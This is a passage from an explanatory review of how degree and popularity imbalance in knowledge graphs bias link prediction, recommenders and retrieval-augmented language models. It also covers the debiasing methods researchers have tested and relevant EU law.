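In drug discovery, researchers use link prediction to list genes that may be associated with a disease, and experts choose which to test. *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2021) studied this task on Hetionet, a graph with about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million links. The model TransE ranked the right gene in the top ten 11.8% of the time if the gene had more than 1,000 links, but 1.2% of the time if it had fewer than 200.

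The gene UBC has about 9,400 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene. Only one of those links is to a disease, yet TransE ranked UBC among the top 100 candidates for all 137 diseases. UBC is probably a poor drug target, because it is involved in so many processes that interfering with it would have many side effects. In another graph, OpenBioLink, several genes have about as many links as UBC, and UBC ranked from 232nd to 3,329th for five test diseases.

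Two experiments by Bonner and colleagues show that involvement in more diseases can't fully explain why well-studied genes rank highly. In the first, they added random, biologically meaningless links to TRG, which had a single link and ranked as the least likely candidate for two diseases. After retraining, TRG ranked among the most likely candidates for both. In the second, they replaced the entities at the other end of UBC's links with random ones of the same type, and UBC's rank rose slightly.

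Scores rose with an entity's degree in all five embedding models tested. The models can therefore miss a rare entity that is the right answer or propose a popular one that is wrong.

### Giving rare answers more weight

One solution is to change how the test averages its results. Moon and Ko (2026), in *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?*, propose a measure called PROBE, which gives each question a weight:

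w = 1 / (ε + δ)^β

Here δ is the number of training triples that contain the missing entity, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The final score is the weighted average of the individual question scores. A second exponent sets how heavily the measure penalises low ranks, and at its usual value of 1 the question scores are almost the same as reciprocal ranks.

The exponent β sets how much extra weight rare answers get. At β = 0 all questions count equally, and at β = 1 an answer with 100 training triples counts a hundredth as much as an answer with one. The table applies the formula to the two models from the citizenship test, using reciprocal ranks.

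| β | Weight of a France question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

Moon and Ko tested four real models, two based on embeddings (TuckER and RotatE) and two that learn logical rules (pLogicNet and RNNLogic). The models' ranking changed on both datasets.

| Model | FB15K-237, β = 0 | FB15K-237, β = 0.8 | WN18RR, β = 0 | WN18RR, β = 0.8 |
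|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.355 (1st) | 0.194 (2nd) | 0.469 (3rd) | 0.367 (3rd) |
| pLogicNet | 0.324 (2nd) | 0.204 (1st) | 0.474 (2nd) | 0.354 (4th) |
| RNNLogic | 0.320 (3rd) | 0.170 (4th) | 0.482 (1st) | 0.368 (2nd) |
| RotatE | 0.314 (4th) | 0.177 (3rd) | 0.464 (4th) | 0.375 (1st) |

A popular entity can still be rare in a particular role. Barack Obama, for example, appears in many triples but hardly any about sports teams. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, therefore use two measures of popularity, the entity's share of all entity mentions in the graph, δ(e), and the share of that entity's triples that use the relation, δ(r|e):

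w = 1 / (ε₁ + δ(e))^β × 1 / (ε₂ + δ(r|e))^β

If the two constants are small enough to ignore, the entity's total number of triples cancels out, and the weight depends only on how often the entity occurs with that relation. This count is essentially Shomer and colleagues' tail-relation degree. If the entity never occurs with the relation, the second part of the weight depends entirely on ε₂, and a few such questions could dominate the score. This may have happened on FB15K-237, where TuckER scored 0.098 at β = 0.8, close to the 0.104 it scored on Shomer and colleagues' group with a tail-relation degree of zero.

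The newer study tested six models on six graphs and confirmed that pLogicNet overtakes TuckER on FB15K-237 as β rises. On WN18RR, pLogicNet came first at every β, whereas in the earlier paper it fell from second place to last. The new weights can't be the only reason for this difference, because pLogicNet's score was already higher at β = 0 (0.496 against 0.474), where popularity has no effect.

The top model was usually the same with and without the weights. The top model at β = 0.8 differed from the one at β = 0 on only two of the six graphs, and on one of those the winning margin was about 0.001. A high β also makes the score depend on fewer questions, so chance affects it more. Both papers average results over three training runs, which does not show how much the results would change with different test questions. Reporting accuracy separately for rare and common answers, as Bonner and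 colleagues recommend, would avoid the need to choose β.

All the models in both papers date from 2022 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### What about entities the benchmark leaves out?

Weights can't compensate for entities that are missing from the benchmark. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found that the contents of YAGO3-10 closely match a simple rule that keeps a fact only if both its entities have at least ten facts. This rule would exclude Eva, who has two.

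Li tested whether such omissions change which model scores best. The test used WN18RR because WordNet, its source, still contains everything the benchmark left out. WN18RR keeps about 41,000 of the 112,000 WordNet entries that have the relevant relations. Half of the omitted entries have only one link, compared with 8% of those kept. Li trained models on the larger graph and added the omitted entries to the candidates the models ranked.

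Only one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DistMult had been slightly ahead of ConvE on AUC (the probability that a model scores the right answer above a randomly chosen candidate), but ConvE overtook it. The order did not change on mean reciprocal rank, or on AUC after Li reweighted the added entries to match the degrees of the benchmark's entries. This is reassuring about the rankings, but the main test kept WN18RR's original questions. It therefore measured whether models rank rare entries above the right answer, not how well they answer questions about rare entries. WordNet is also a dictionary, and a graph of people might give different results.

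### When does this become a social problem?

A graph may contain fewer facts about people in one group because of who edits it or what its sources cover. If models are less accurate for people with fewer recorded facts, they will be less accurate for that group, even if they treat people with the same number of facts alike.

Suppose a model finds 70% of the engineers with many recorded facts and 30% of those with few, regardless of gender. If 40% of male engineers and 60% of female engineers have few facts, the model will find 54% of the men and 46% of the women. The gap of eight percentage points comes entirely from the larger share of women with few recorded facts.

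The studies in this section compare rare and common entities without checking which social groups the entities belong to, so none of them measured this effect. *TopoFair* (2026), a study of fairness in link prediction, describes research on how graph structure affects fairness as limited and too focused on homophily. The closest evidence so far is Das and Soni's North–South split, which may partly reflect data coverage.

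The size of the effect is also hard to estimate from the available figures. Zhang and Terveen found only slightly fewer facts in women's Wikidata entries than in men's, but the number of facts may matter less than whether the graph contains the relevant ones, such as at least one occupation.

A direct test would compare a model's accuracy for women and men, or for people from different countries, before and after matching them on the number and type of recorded facts. If matching removed the accuracy gap, having fewer recorded facts would be the likely cause, and adding facts might help more than making the model ignore gender. If the gap remained, it would have to come from something else, such as associations the model has learned between gender and occupation.

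## What happens when a knowledge graph feeds a recommender or a language model?

People usually encounter a knowledge graph's predictions through another system, such as a film recommender or a chatbot. The recommender also learns from what its users bought or watched, and the chatbot's language model also learns from its training text. These sources have their own biases, which can add to the graph's bias or offset it.

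### How a recommender follows paths

A recommender can treat its customers as entities in the graph. Suppose Eva has watched the film *Harbour*, and its director, Ines Roy, also made *Night Ferry*. The recommender can then follow this path:

Eva → watched → *Harbour* → directed by → Ines Roy → directed → *Night Ferry*

The path produces both a recommendation and an explanation, "because you watched another film by Ines Roy". Other paths run through other customers, for instance from *Harbour* to Finn, who also watched it, then to Finn's other films. PGPR (policy-guided path reasoning), a widely tested method from 2019, learns by trial and error which link to follow at each step. It earns a reward when its path ends at something the customer chose.

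Customers with little history are at a disadvantage in two ways. If every film leads to five others, Eva's one film gives the recommender five paths to choose from, while Finn's twenty films give it a hundred. Finn also supplies twenty times as many training examples. If people like Finn choose films by director, the model learns to follow director links, even if Eva cares more about actors.

Films with few links lose out as well, because the recommender can suggest only films that a path reaches. If nobody has recorded who directed *Night Ferry*, the path above doesn't exist. If few people have watched it, paths through other customers rarely lead to it. Viewing is usually very uneven. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* that about 20% of the films in MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, receive about 65% of the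 ratings.

A knowledge graph could help, since a recorded director links even an unwatched film to viewers of that director's other films, but only if the graph describes the film well. Naeimi and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) argue in *PBiLoss* that graph neural networks make popular items even more dominant, because each round of combining neighbours spreads the most common preferences further. They added a training penalty on popular items, which reduced two measures of the link between popularity and rank by up to 10%. But their graphs contain only users and items, so the result doesn't show whether facts about the items would help.

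### Do inactive customers get worse recommendations?

Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*, tested this on four sets of Amazon purchases: clothing, beauty products, mobile phones, and CDs and vinyl. Each set had its own knowledge graph, which included facts such as a product's brand. They called the 5% of customers with the most purchases active and the other 95% inactive. The active customers were not necessarily heavy shoppers, since the cut-off in the clothing data was somewhere between 9 and 14 purchases. About three quarters of the customers in that data had only four or five.

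Inactive customers' paths were also less varied. Fu and colleagues measured variety with Simpson's index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

diversity = 1 − (sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

N is the customer's number of paths and nᵢ is the number of paths of kind i, such as "same brand" or "bought by a similar customer". The result is the chance that two paths picked at random are of different kinds. With nine paths of one kind and one of another, it is 1 − 72/90 = 0.2. With five of each, it is 1 − 40/90 ≈ 0.56.

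Their remedy re-ranks the output of an existing recommender:

1. Take the recommender's candidate products and the paths that lead to them.
2. Give the candidates a fairness score, which rewards kinds of path that are rare in the customer's history and products that several kinds of path reach.
3. Choose ten products per customer so that the total predicted preference is as high as possible, within two limits. The gap between active and inactive customers must be smaller than in the original recommender, both in recommendation quality and in the fairness score.
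4. Sort the ten by a mixture of predicted preference and fairness score.

The limits in step 3 require the gaps to shrink, but not by any particular amount. Checking the first limit requires knowing which recommendations are right, and the paper doesn't specify which purchases the program used to check them. If it used the test purchases, the results below overstate how well the method works.

The table shows quality as NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), in percent. A right answer at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. If a customer has only one right answer, the score is 100% when it is ranked first and 50% when it is ranked third. HeteroEmbed is an embedding model related to TransE, and KGAT is a graph attention network.

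| Products and model | Inactive, before → after | Active, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, HeteroEmbed | 3.12 → 3.48 | 5.13 → 3.69 | 2.01 → 0.21 |
| Clothing, PGPR | 2.79 → 3.09 | 4.20 → 3.32 | 1.41 → 0.23 |
| Clothing, KGAT | 2.93 → 3.12 | 4.74 → 4.84 | 1.81 → 1.72 |
| Phones, HeteroEmbed | 5.65 → 6.04 | 9.40 → 9.28 | 3.75 → 3.25 |
| Beauty, HeteroEmbed | 6.08 → 6.45 | 11.93 → 12.23 | 5.86 → 5.78 |

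Inactive customers got better recommendations with every model and every type of product, which is the study's most encouraging result. The gap nearly closed only for clothing, and only with two of the three models. With HeteroEmbed, about 80% of that reduction came from worse scores for active customers. Their lists contained slightly more right products than before, judging by a second measure that ignores order, but the right products must have been further down. On that second measure the gap hardly changed, from 1.11 to 1.07 points. (The table leaves out CDs because the published scores for inactive customers are identical for HeteroEmbed and PGPR before re-ranking, which is probably a mistake.)

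Part of the original gap may also come from the test itself. The test hides a share of each customer's purchases and checks whether the recommender finds them, so active customers have more right answers to find. Random recommendations would score about 1.5 times as high on average for a customer with six hidden purchases as for a customer with two. A comparison with random recommendations would show how much of the gap the recommenders cause.

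Fu and colleagues were concerned about poorer customers, who tend to buy less. They had no data on income, though, and someone may have few purchases on Amazon because they are new or shop elsewhere. The study shows that recommenders serve people with few recorded purchases less well, but it doesn't show which social groups those people belong to.

### Do men and women get equally good recommendations?

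Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact*, had users' gender and age. They set out to compare seven path-based recommenders but could get only three to run. They tested these on MovieLens, with a graph from DBpedia, and on listening data from the music site Last.fm, with a graph from Freebase. They also compared them with three models that use the same graphs but give no paths.

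Recommendation quality differed little between men and women for all six models. The share of the film catalogue recommended to each group differed more, by 8.4 percentage points with PGPR and 6 with KGAT. However, about 72% of MovieLens users are men, and a larger group receives more recommendation lists, which together cover more films even if the recommender treats both groups alike. Comparing equal numbers of men and women would remove this effect.

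The consequences for the people who make films and music are easier to see.

| Model | Gives paths | Films recommended to anyone | Music recommended to anyone | Exposure gap, films | Exposure gap, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGPR | yes | 42% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| UCPR | yes | 25% | 41% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CAFE | yes | 21% | 11% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| KGAT | no | 75% | 89% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| CKE | no | 70% | 91% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
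| CFKG | no | 16% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The path-based models recommended a much smaller part of the catalogue than KGAT and CKE did. Between 53% and 78% of their film recommendations were absent from a list of the most popular films, compared with 11% to 29% for the other three models, so they weren't simply recommending bestsellers. They seem to keep recommending a limited set of less popular films, perhaps the ones with the most useful links. Balloccu and colleagues suggest that the graph has too few paths to the rest of the catalogue.

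The last two columns show the difference in exposure between demographic groups of directors or artists, where lower is fairer. Path-based models had a larger average gap than the other models (0.28 against 0.21 for films, and 0.30 against 0.23 for music), although the text of the study says their exposure was fairer. With only three models of each type, neither difference is statistically significant, so these results don't show which type is fairer.

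### Who gets a good explanation?

A recommender can give two people equally good suggestions and still explain them better to one than to the other. With the recommender UCPR, the share of recommendations that came with an explanation differed by up to 12 percentage points between men and women. Balloccu and colleagues concluded that there were "no remarkable disparate impacts on explanation quality", which is hard to reconcile with the 12-point gap, though the other gaps they report were at most five points.

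The same team had earlier tried to improve the explanations. *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 104 people, in which 65% preferred explanations that mention something they had watched recently and 70% preferred a list with varied kinds of explanation. When asked about the actor or director in the explanation, 40% wanted a popular one, 24% wanted an unpopular one, and 36% didn't care.

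On MovieLens, PGPR scored 0.12 for explanation diversity, so a list of ten films typically came with one kind of explanation, or occasionally two. A common kind is that another user with similar tastes watched the film, which tells people little because they don't know that user. *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (2022) attributes much of this lack of variety to the graph, where some relations are far more common than others.

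Re-ranking for diversity raised the score to 0.29 on MovieLens and from 0.13 to 0.48 on Last.fm, with little loss of accuracy. Before re-ranking, PGPR's NDCG on MovieLens was 0.034 higher for men than for women, about a tenth of its overall score. Re-ranking for diversity alone left that gap unchanged, but also favoring popular actors and directors widened it to 0.048. The study's summary, that re-ranking improves explanations without making unfairness worse, therefore overstates the results.

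The study defines a popular director or actor as one with many links in the graph. If editors have recorded fewer films for women directors, explanations that prefer popular names will name those directors less often, even when their films are on the list. The experiment did not measure this drawback.

### Two ways to give a language model facts from a graph

Developers can build a graph's facts into a language model during training. They may turn triples into sentences and train the model on them, or train embeddings of the graph's entities and feed those vectors into the model. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and look facts up when someone asks a question, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A program identifies the entities in the question, fetches triples about them, and adds these to the model's input.

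Suppose someone asks a retrieval system to list the engineers in the family of six. The graph returns Ben, Cleo and Dan, and the answer omits Eva and Finn because nobody has recorded their jobs. If someone asks what Eva does for a living, the graph returns nothing useful. The language model may reply that the answer is unknown, or it may guess from her name or her mother's job. The missing records cause the first error, while a wrong guess about Eva would also reflect the model's training text.

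The two approaches also differ in how easy they are to correct. Once someone adds Eva's job to the graph, a retrieval system can use it for the next question, but a model with the facts built in needs more training to learn it.

In *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (2024), Angelie Kraft and Eloïse Soulier criticise the assumption that either approach makes a model more objective. They argue that developers tend to treat bias as a problem of statistical learning and knowledge as neutral. But the knowledge usually comes from Wikidata and Wikipedia, which are skewed themselves. Kraft and Soulier therefore doubt that adding it will remove a model's bias.

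Their argument is a convincing warning against trusting a source just because it is called knowledge, but it doesn't show that a skewed source always makes answers worse. Wikidata has too few women engineers, but a model that retrieves Cleo's occupation from it doesn't have to guess. A skewed source is most harmful when the question doesn't specify whom to mention.

### What happens when researchers vary the source?

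Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used open questions of that kind. Their source was the introductory paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, not a graph. A typical question was to name a philosopher whose work had impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the choices. Both answers are correct, so a fair system should choose men and women about equally often over the whole set of questions. A second experiment tested for the same balance between left-leaning and right-leaning statements on political topics, using a source with equal numbers of each.

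The score is the share of answers for one group minus the share for the other. A score of −1 means the model always chose the man or the left-leaning statement, and 0 means an even split.

| Passages retrieved | Llama, gender | Qwen, gender | Llama, politics | Qwen, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.72 | −0.80 |
| One | −0.80 | −0.79 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Five | −0.66 | −0.48 | −0.25 | −0.42 |

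Retrieval made the political answers more balanced but the gender answers much less balanced. About 75% of the biographies were of men, but men made up 90% of the top search results, so the search step added to the skew. Llama then also chose the man 90% of the time, which is unsurprising because it was instructed to answer from the retrieved text. The study also tested the models Gemma and Mistral, which refused to answer most questions without a retrieved passage, so their scores without retrieval are not very informative.

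Zhao and colleagues then controlled the mix of passages at each position and fitted a simple formula:

answer bias = w₁ × (bias of passage 1) + w₂ × (bias of passage 2) + … + the model's own bias

With illustrative weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a model bias of −0.1, the answers score −0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 if the first passage is always about a man and the second always about a woman. Swapping the passages gives +0.2, so the order can matter even when the overall mix is equal. The real weights varied between models, and the formula predicted answers well in 17 of 24 settings. With two passages, using the formula to choose them moved Llama's gender score from −0.80 to 0.02 but made the passages somewhat less relevant.

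A program that retrieves people from Wikidata might well have a similar problem, since its entries on people include about the same share of men as these biographies. The size of the effect is hard to guess, because triples are much shorter than paragraphs and a program can fetch every philosopher in a graph rather than the few that best match a question.

### Retrieval and step-by-step reasoning

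A different kind of test looks at stereotypes. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama-3-8B sentences with a missing word and two ways to fill it, one of which fits a stereotype. An example is "Julius had experience with rescuing BLANK in distress", with the choices "women" and "men". The bias score for a sentence is

max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word))

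so it is zero whenever the model prefers the other word. A score of 2.72 on one sentence means that the model considers the stereotyped word about 15 times as probable as the other.

The retrieved sources were passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia articles or a sample of web pages, not knowledge graphs.

| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
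| Step-by-step reasoning first | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Retrieval reduced the average bias score by about 15% when the model answered directly. When Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step and cite the passages, the score rose well above its starting point. Reasoning without retrieval barely changed the score, from 2.72 to 2.77. The increase appeared only when the model reasoned about retrieved passages, a narrower result than their conclusion that reasoning increases bias.

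The score may also reflect the model's confidence. Suppose a model slightly prefers the stereotyped word in one sentence, with a log difference of 1, and the other word in a second sentence, with a difference of −1. The average score is 0.5. If reasoning makes the model more confident in both choices, and the differences become 4 and −4, the average rises to 2, even though the model still picks the stereotyped word half the time. Counting how often it picks each word would distinguish the two explanations.

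Retrieval didn't always reduce bias either. With Mistral-7B, the bias score on the same sentences rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web pages. For sentences about social class, it rose with both models. On two other test sets, which compare what a model writes about different groups, retrieval reduced both models' overall bias in most comparisons. Parihar and Cheng report bias scores with reasoning only for Llama on the missing-word sentences, from a single run, so the finding about reasoning needs repeating, especially on newer models that reason by default.

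It is also unclear why retrieval helped. The Wikipedia passages are unlikely to mention this Julius, so they probably didn't supply the right answer. Any long, neutral text might have had the same effect, and a comparison with unrelated passages would test this.

These results are a reason to run tests on knowledge graphs, but they may not carry over. A handful of triples may not provide the benefit if it comes from long, varied text, though precise triples might avoid the harm if it comes from reasoning about loosely related passages. But a model could still infer from (Ada, occupation, nurse) and (Eva, parent, Ada) that Eva is probably a nurse, and cite the graph as evidence. One could test this by asking a model the same questions with Eva's job missing from the graph and with it filled in, each time with and without step-by-step reasoning.

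## Should the graph itself be corrected, and does correcting it work?

If an editor records Eva's job, every program that uses the graph can benefit. Proposals to make a graph less skewed by deleting true facts or inventing false ones are more controversial.

The effects of a correction depend on which copy of the graph changes. If someone adds an invented woman engineer to Wikidata, anyone who looks up engineers may get a false answer. A developer who adds her only to a private training copy affects one model's vectors, and readers never see the false entry. The experiments below all changed training copies, so they don't show what would happen if editors changed a public graph.

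### Popes, generals and presidents

In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (2018), Janowicz, Yan and colleagues took every pope, US five-star general and US president from DBpedia and added each one's gender, which DBpedia lacked. They then ran AMIE+, a program that searches a graph for rules. It produced three rules, that popes are male, that US five-star generals are male and that US presidents are male, all with very high confidence because the graph contained no exceptions.

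All three rules fit the facts, but for different reasons.

| Group | Why all are men | Must the next one be a man? |
|---|---|---|
| Popes | The office is open only to men | Yes, under the present rules |
| Five-star generals | Only men held the rank, which is no longer in use | There is no next one |
| Presidents | Only men have won so far | No, a woman may hold the office |

Only the third rule is likely to mislead, for example if a program uses it to suggest careers. The triples look the same in all three cases, so a program cannot tell the rules apart by counting them. Someone has to supply the missing knowledge, perhaps as a separate fact about who is eligible for each office.

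Most occupations are harder to sort than these three. For example, no law keeps men out of nursing, but the shortage of male nurses isn't due to chance either.

### Record, correct or flag?

One view is that a graph should describe the world as it is. A historian who counts female US presidents should get zero, and a researcher who studies discrimination in engineering needs the real number of women engineers. Adding fictional women to the graph would destroy the evidence of inequality.

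A graph can be accurate and still depend on a choice about what to include. Janowicz and colleagues compare three sources that all have a category for theatres but would produce different maps of them. GeoNames aims to list every existing theatre, DBpedia lists those of cultural or historical interest, and the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names lists those that matter for works of art.

Kraft and Usbeck object to making predictions even from an accurate graph. They want predictions to start from the world "as it should be", and conclude that graphs may be suitable as sources of historical facts but not for inferring people's attributes. Separating the two uses is sensible, but applying their conclusion as a general rule would also rule out harmless guesses, such as that someone from Brazil probably speaks Portuguese.

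A second view is that editors should correct the graph where it doesn't match the world. When Janowicz and colleagues mapped over a million DBpedia entities, coverage followed population closely in Europe, Japan, Australia and the US, but not in large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. Adding the missing places would make the graph both fairer and more accurate. Radstok and colleagues also favor working on the data, arguing that debiasing a model removes only the bias its detector can find, and that an expert should make sure the data suit their purpose. Correcting the graph would not help with the presidents, because nothing is missing from that record.

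A third option is to keep the facts and warn users about the skew. Kraft and Usbeck recommend publishing each graph with a description of who contributed, how they chose the data and what its limits are. For disputed facts, such as those about Catalonia, Demartini suggested storing both answers with a note of how much support each has. Warnings take little work, but a model such as TransE trains only on the triples, so a warning won't change Eva's predicted job unless a developer acts on it.

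The three views are mostly compatible. Editors can fill gaps and publish warnings without adding anything false, and developers can alter the copies of the graph they use for training. The hard cases are skews that accurately reflect the world, because developers must decide whether a model should learn them.

### Who decides which associations are acceptable?

Janowicz and colleagues warn that debiasing is never neutral, because it relies on social norms that may differ between countries. A government could use the same methods for censorship. They hope a wide range of contributors and graphs will give some protection, though it would also make results less consistent.

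In practice, the developers decide which attributes are sensitive and when a model may use them. Fisher and colleagues chose gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality. They then listed the cases in which a model may use each one, covering 60 relations in Freebase, 88 in Wikidata, and many individual professions. For example, a model may use gender and religion to predict that someone is a nun, but none of the four to predict that someone is a doctor. Wikidata had about 12,000 professions, too many to label by hand, so they used a program that allowed 1,411 of them based on keywords and categories.

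They don't claim that the lists are right, and leave the choice to whoever uses the method. One entry in the Wikidata list is questionable because it lets a model use gender to predict someone's spouse. Most recorded marriages join a man and a woman, so a model that uses gender will tend to rank a man's husband below women he never married.

Nearly all the studies use data that records only two genders, which can also hide a model's worse performance for non-binary people. If a model's average error is 0.5 for men, 0.5 for women and 2 for non-binary people, a bias score that compares only men and women will be zero.

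Checking one attribute at a time can also hide gaps. A graph whose engineers are 50 white men and 50 Black women is balanced by gender and by race, but none of its engineers are white women or Black men. Du and colleagues, whose Freebase data records only two genders, call for work on non-binary people and on combinations of attributes.

### What does EU law require?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable measures against them. This duty would fall on a company that trains such software on Wikidata, not on Wikidata's editors. Amendments approved in June 2026 keep the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026) but postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment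 and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers of any AI system or model may process sensitive personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Previously, this permission covered only high-risk systems. Under EU data protection law, such data includes ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation but not gender, so the change matters most for audits of attributes other than gender.

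### Does deleting the sensitive facts work?

The simplest intervention is to delete every gender triple before training. In the family graph, deleting Eva's gender triple was enough to change her predicted job from nurse to engineer. But in a larger graph, other facts can reveal a person's gender.

Fisher and colleagues deleted all gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality triples from FB15K, trained TransE on the rest, and trained a small neural network to predict the deleted attributes from people's vectors. The table shows the network's accuracy.

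| | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 76.7% | 29.2% | 14.2% | 59.4% |
| After deleting the triples | 85.3% | 40.2% | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| With the triples left in | 99.0% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 79.9% |

Deletion removed about 61% of the network's advantage over guessing for gender, but only about 29% for ethnicity. Fisher and colleagues suspect that related facts explain the rest, since the languages people speak are clues to their nationality and their professions are clues to their gender, but they didn't test this.

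A developer could also delete first names, spouses and sports teams. But occupations reveal gender too, and the model can't learn about occupations if they are deleted. Deleting everything that correlates with gender would leave very little to train on.

In the experiment, the attributes could still be recovered after deletion, but the results don't show how much deletion changes predictions about jobs. Fisher and colleagues changed the training procedure instead of pursuing deletion further.

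### Does adding missing facts help?

Adding true facts is the least controversial change, but its effect on predictions is harder to foresee. In the small TransE example, for instance, the engineer vector ended up at (1, 0.5). Recording the two missing jobs adds ½ × (1, 0.5) for Finn and ½ × (−1, 0.5) for Eva, which moves the vector to (1, 1).

Suppose we add a man and a woman to the graph without recording their jobs. The table shows how strongly the model predicts that each is an engineer. The nurse score is the same number with the opposite sign, so the model ranks nurse first whenever the engineer score is negative.

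| Facts added before training | Engineers (men, women) | New man's score | New woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Eva's and Finn's jobs | 3, 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Eva's job only | 2, 2 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| Both jobs and one invented woman engineer | 3, 3 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Recording both jobs raises both scores, because engineers become more common, but the gap between the new man and the new woman stays at 2. Recording only Eva's job halves the gap to 1 but leaves Finn's job unrecorded. The remaining gap persists even with equal numbers of male and female engineers because the only nurse is a woman.

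Making a graph more complete therefore may not make its predictions fairer. Researchers could test this on a real graph by recording missing jobs for half of the women, then checking whether a model finds the hidden jobs of the other half more often. They would also need to add the same number of facts about men in a separate run, since more data of any kind might help.

None of the studies in this section ran that test. Radstok and colleagues, who added real women to two graphs, conclude that balancing improves a model's "overall prediction capabilities". But they measured only the share of women among the top 100 people predicted for each occupation, not whether the predictions were right.

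Corrections may also take years to reach a model. Researchers still train on old extracts such as FB15K, which don't change when someone edits Wikidata. Kraft and Usbeck recommend events at which volunteers write about underrepresented groups, but add that such work will only have an effect if researchers update their test sets.

### Can one balance an occupation?

Balancing means giving an occupation similar numbers of men and women. Fisher and colleagues point out that this can't be a general solution, using US presidents as an example. No woman has held the office, so a developer would have to invent female presidents, which would distort the training data, or delete the men, which would leave no presidents in it.

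For most occupations, there are real women who could be added to a graph. Radstok and colleagues added women from the full Wikidata and DBpedia, but men remained the majority of politicians, writers and physicists in the Wikidata graph, probably because the criteria for selecting women were so strict.

TransE's results on that graph often overshot the balance in the data. Radstok and colleagues also removed some men from the DBpedia graph, where the results varied more.

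| Occupation | Women, original graph | Women, balanced graph | Women in TransE's top 100 | Women in DistMult's top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officeholder | 9% | 54% | 84% | 53% |
| Scientist | 3% | 54% | 68% | 49% |
| Royalty | 29% | 56% | 75% | 61% |
| Athlete | 0.5% | 57% | 45% | 22% |
| Sports manager | 0% | 14% | 15% | 12% |

The last two columns come from models trained on the balanced graph. Balancing makes the predictions less male, but the result depends on the model. DistMult's predictions came close to the graph's gender mix for four occupations, but it ranked mostly men as athletes when most athletes in the graph were women. A developer who needs a particular gender mix would have to check the predictions as well as the data.

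Radstok and colleagues also rebalanced the embeddings with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial examples by mixing existing ones. This worked less well, and the predictions did not become balanced. They suspect that mixing women's vectors only produces more vectors in the same region. In the family example, all three women are at (−1, 0), so every mixture of them is also at (−1, 0).

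Du and colleagues went further and invented women outright. They worked with TransE on FB5M, a Freebase extract, and measured bias in an occupation as

group bias = (average error for women) − (average error for men)

The error is the squared distance between the occupation's vector and the sum of the person's vector and the relation's vector. The averages cover people who have the occupation, so a positive score means the model links men to the occupation more easily.

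In one experiment, researchers added invented women to the graph for each occupation that had more men than women. The number added was half the difference, up to 10,000. Engineering had 3,761 men and 113 women, so they added 1,824 women. The graph recorded only the gender and occupation of each invented woman. After retraining, the size of the bias score fell by 90% for physicist and 41% for architect, but only 15% for actor and 7% for nurse.

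These reductions may not reflect much improvement for real women. An invented woman has so few facts that the model can easily place her close to her occupation. If she is included in the score, the average error for women falls even when the model does no better on any real woman. Scoring only the original people would avoid this problem.

### Can one find the facts that cause the bias?

Balancing treats all facts about an occupation alike. Du and colleagues also tried to measure how much each training triple contributes to the bias, so that they could delete those that contribute most. The direct method is to remove one triple, retrain the model and measure the change in bias, but doing this for every triple would mean retraining the model millions of times.

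An *influence function* estimates the answer without retraining:

change in bias ≈ (1/n) × (bias gradient) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (triple's gradient)

Here n is the number of training triples. The triple's gradient measures how its error changes as the vectors move, and the curvature measures how sharply the total error over all the triples rises as the vectors move away from their trained values. Together these determine how far the vectors move, and the bias gradient converts that movement into a change in the bias score.

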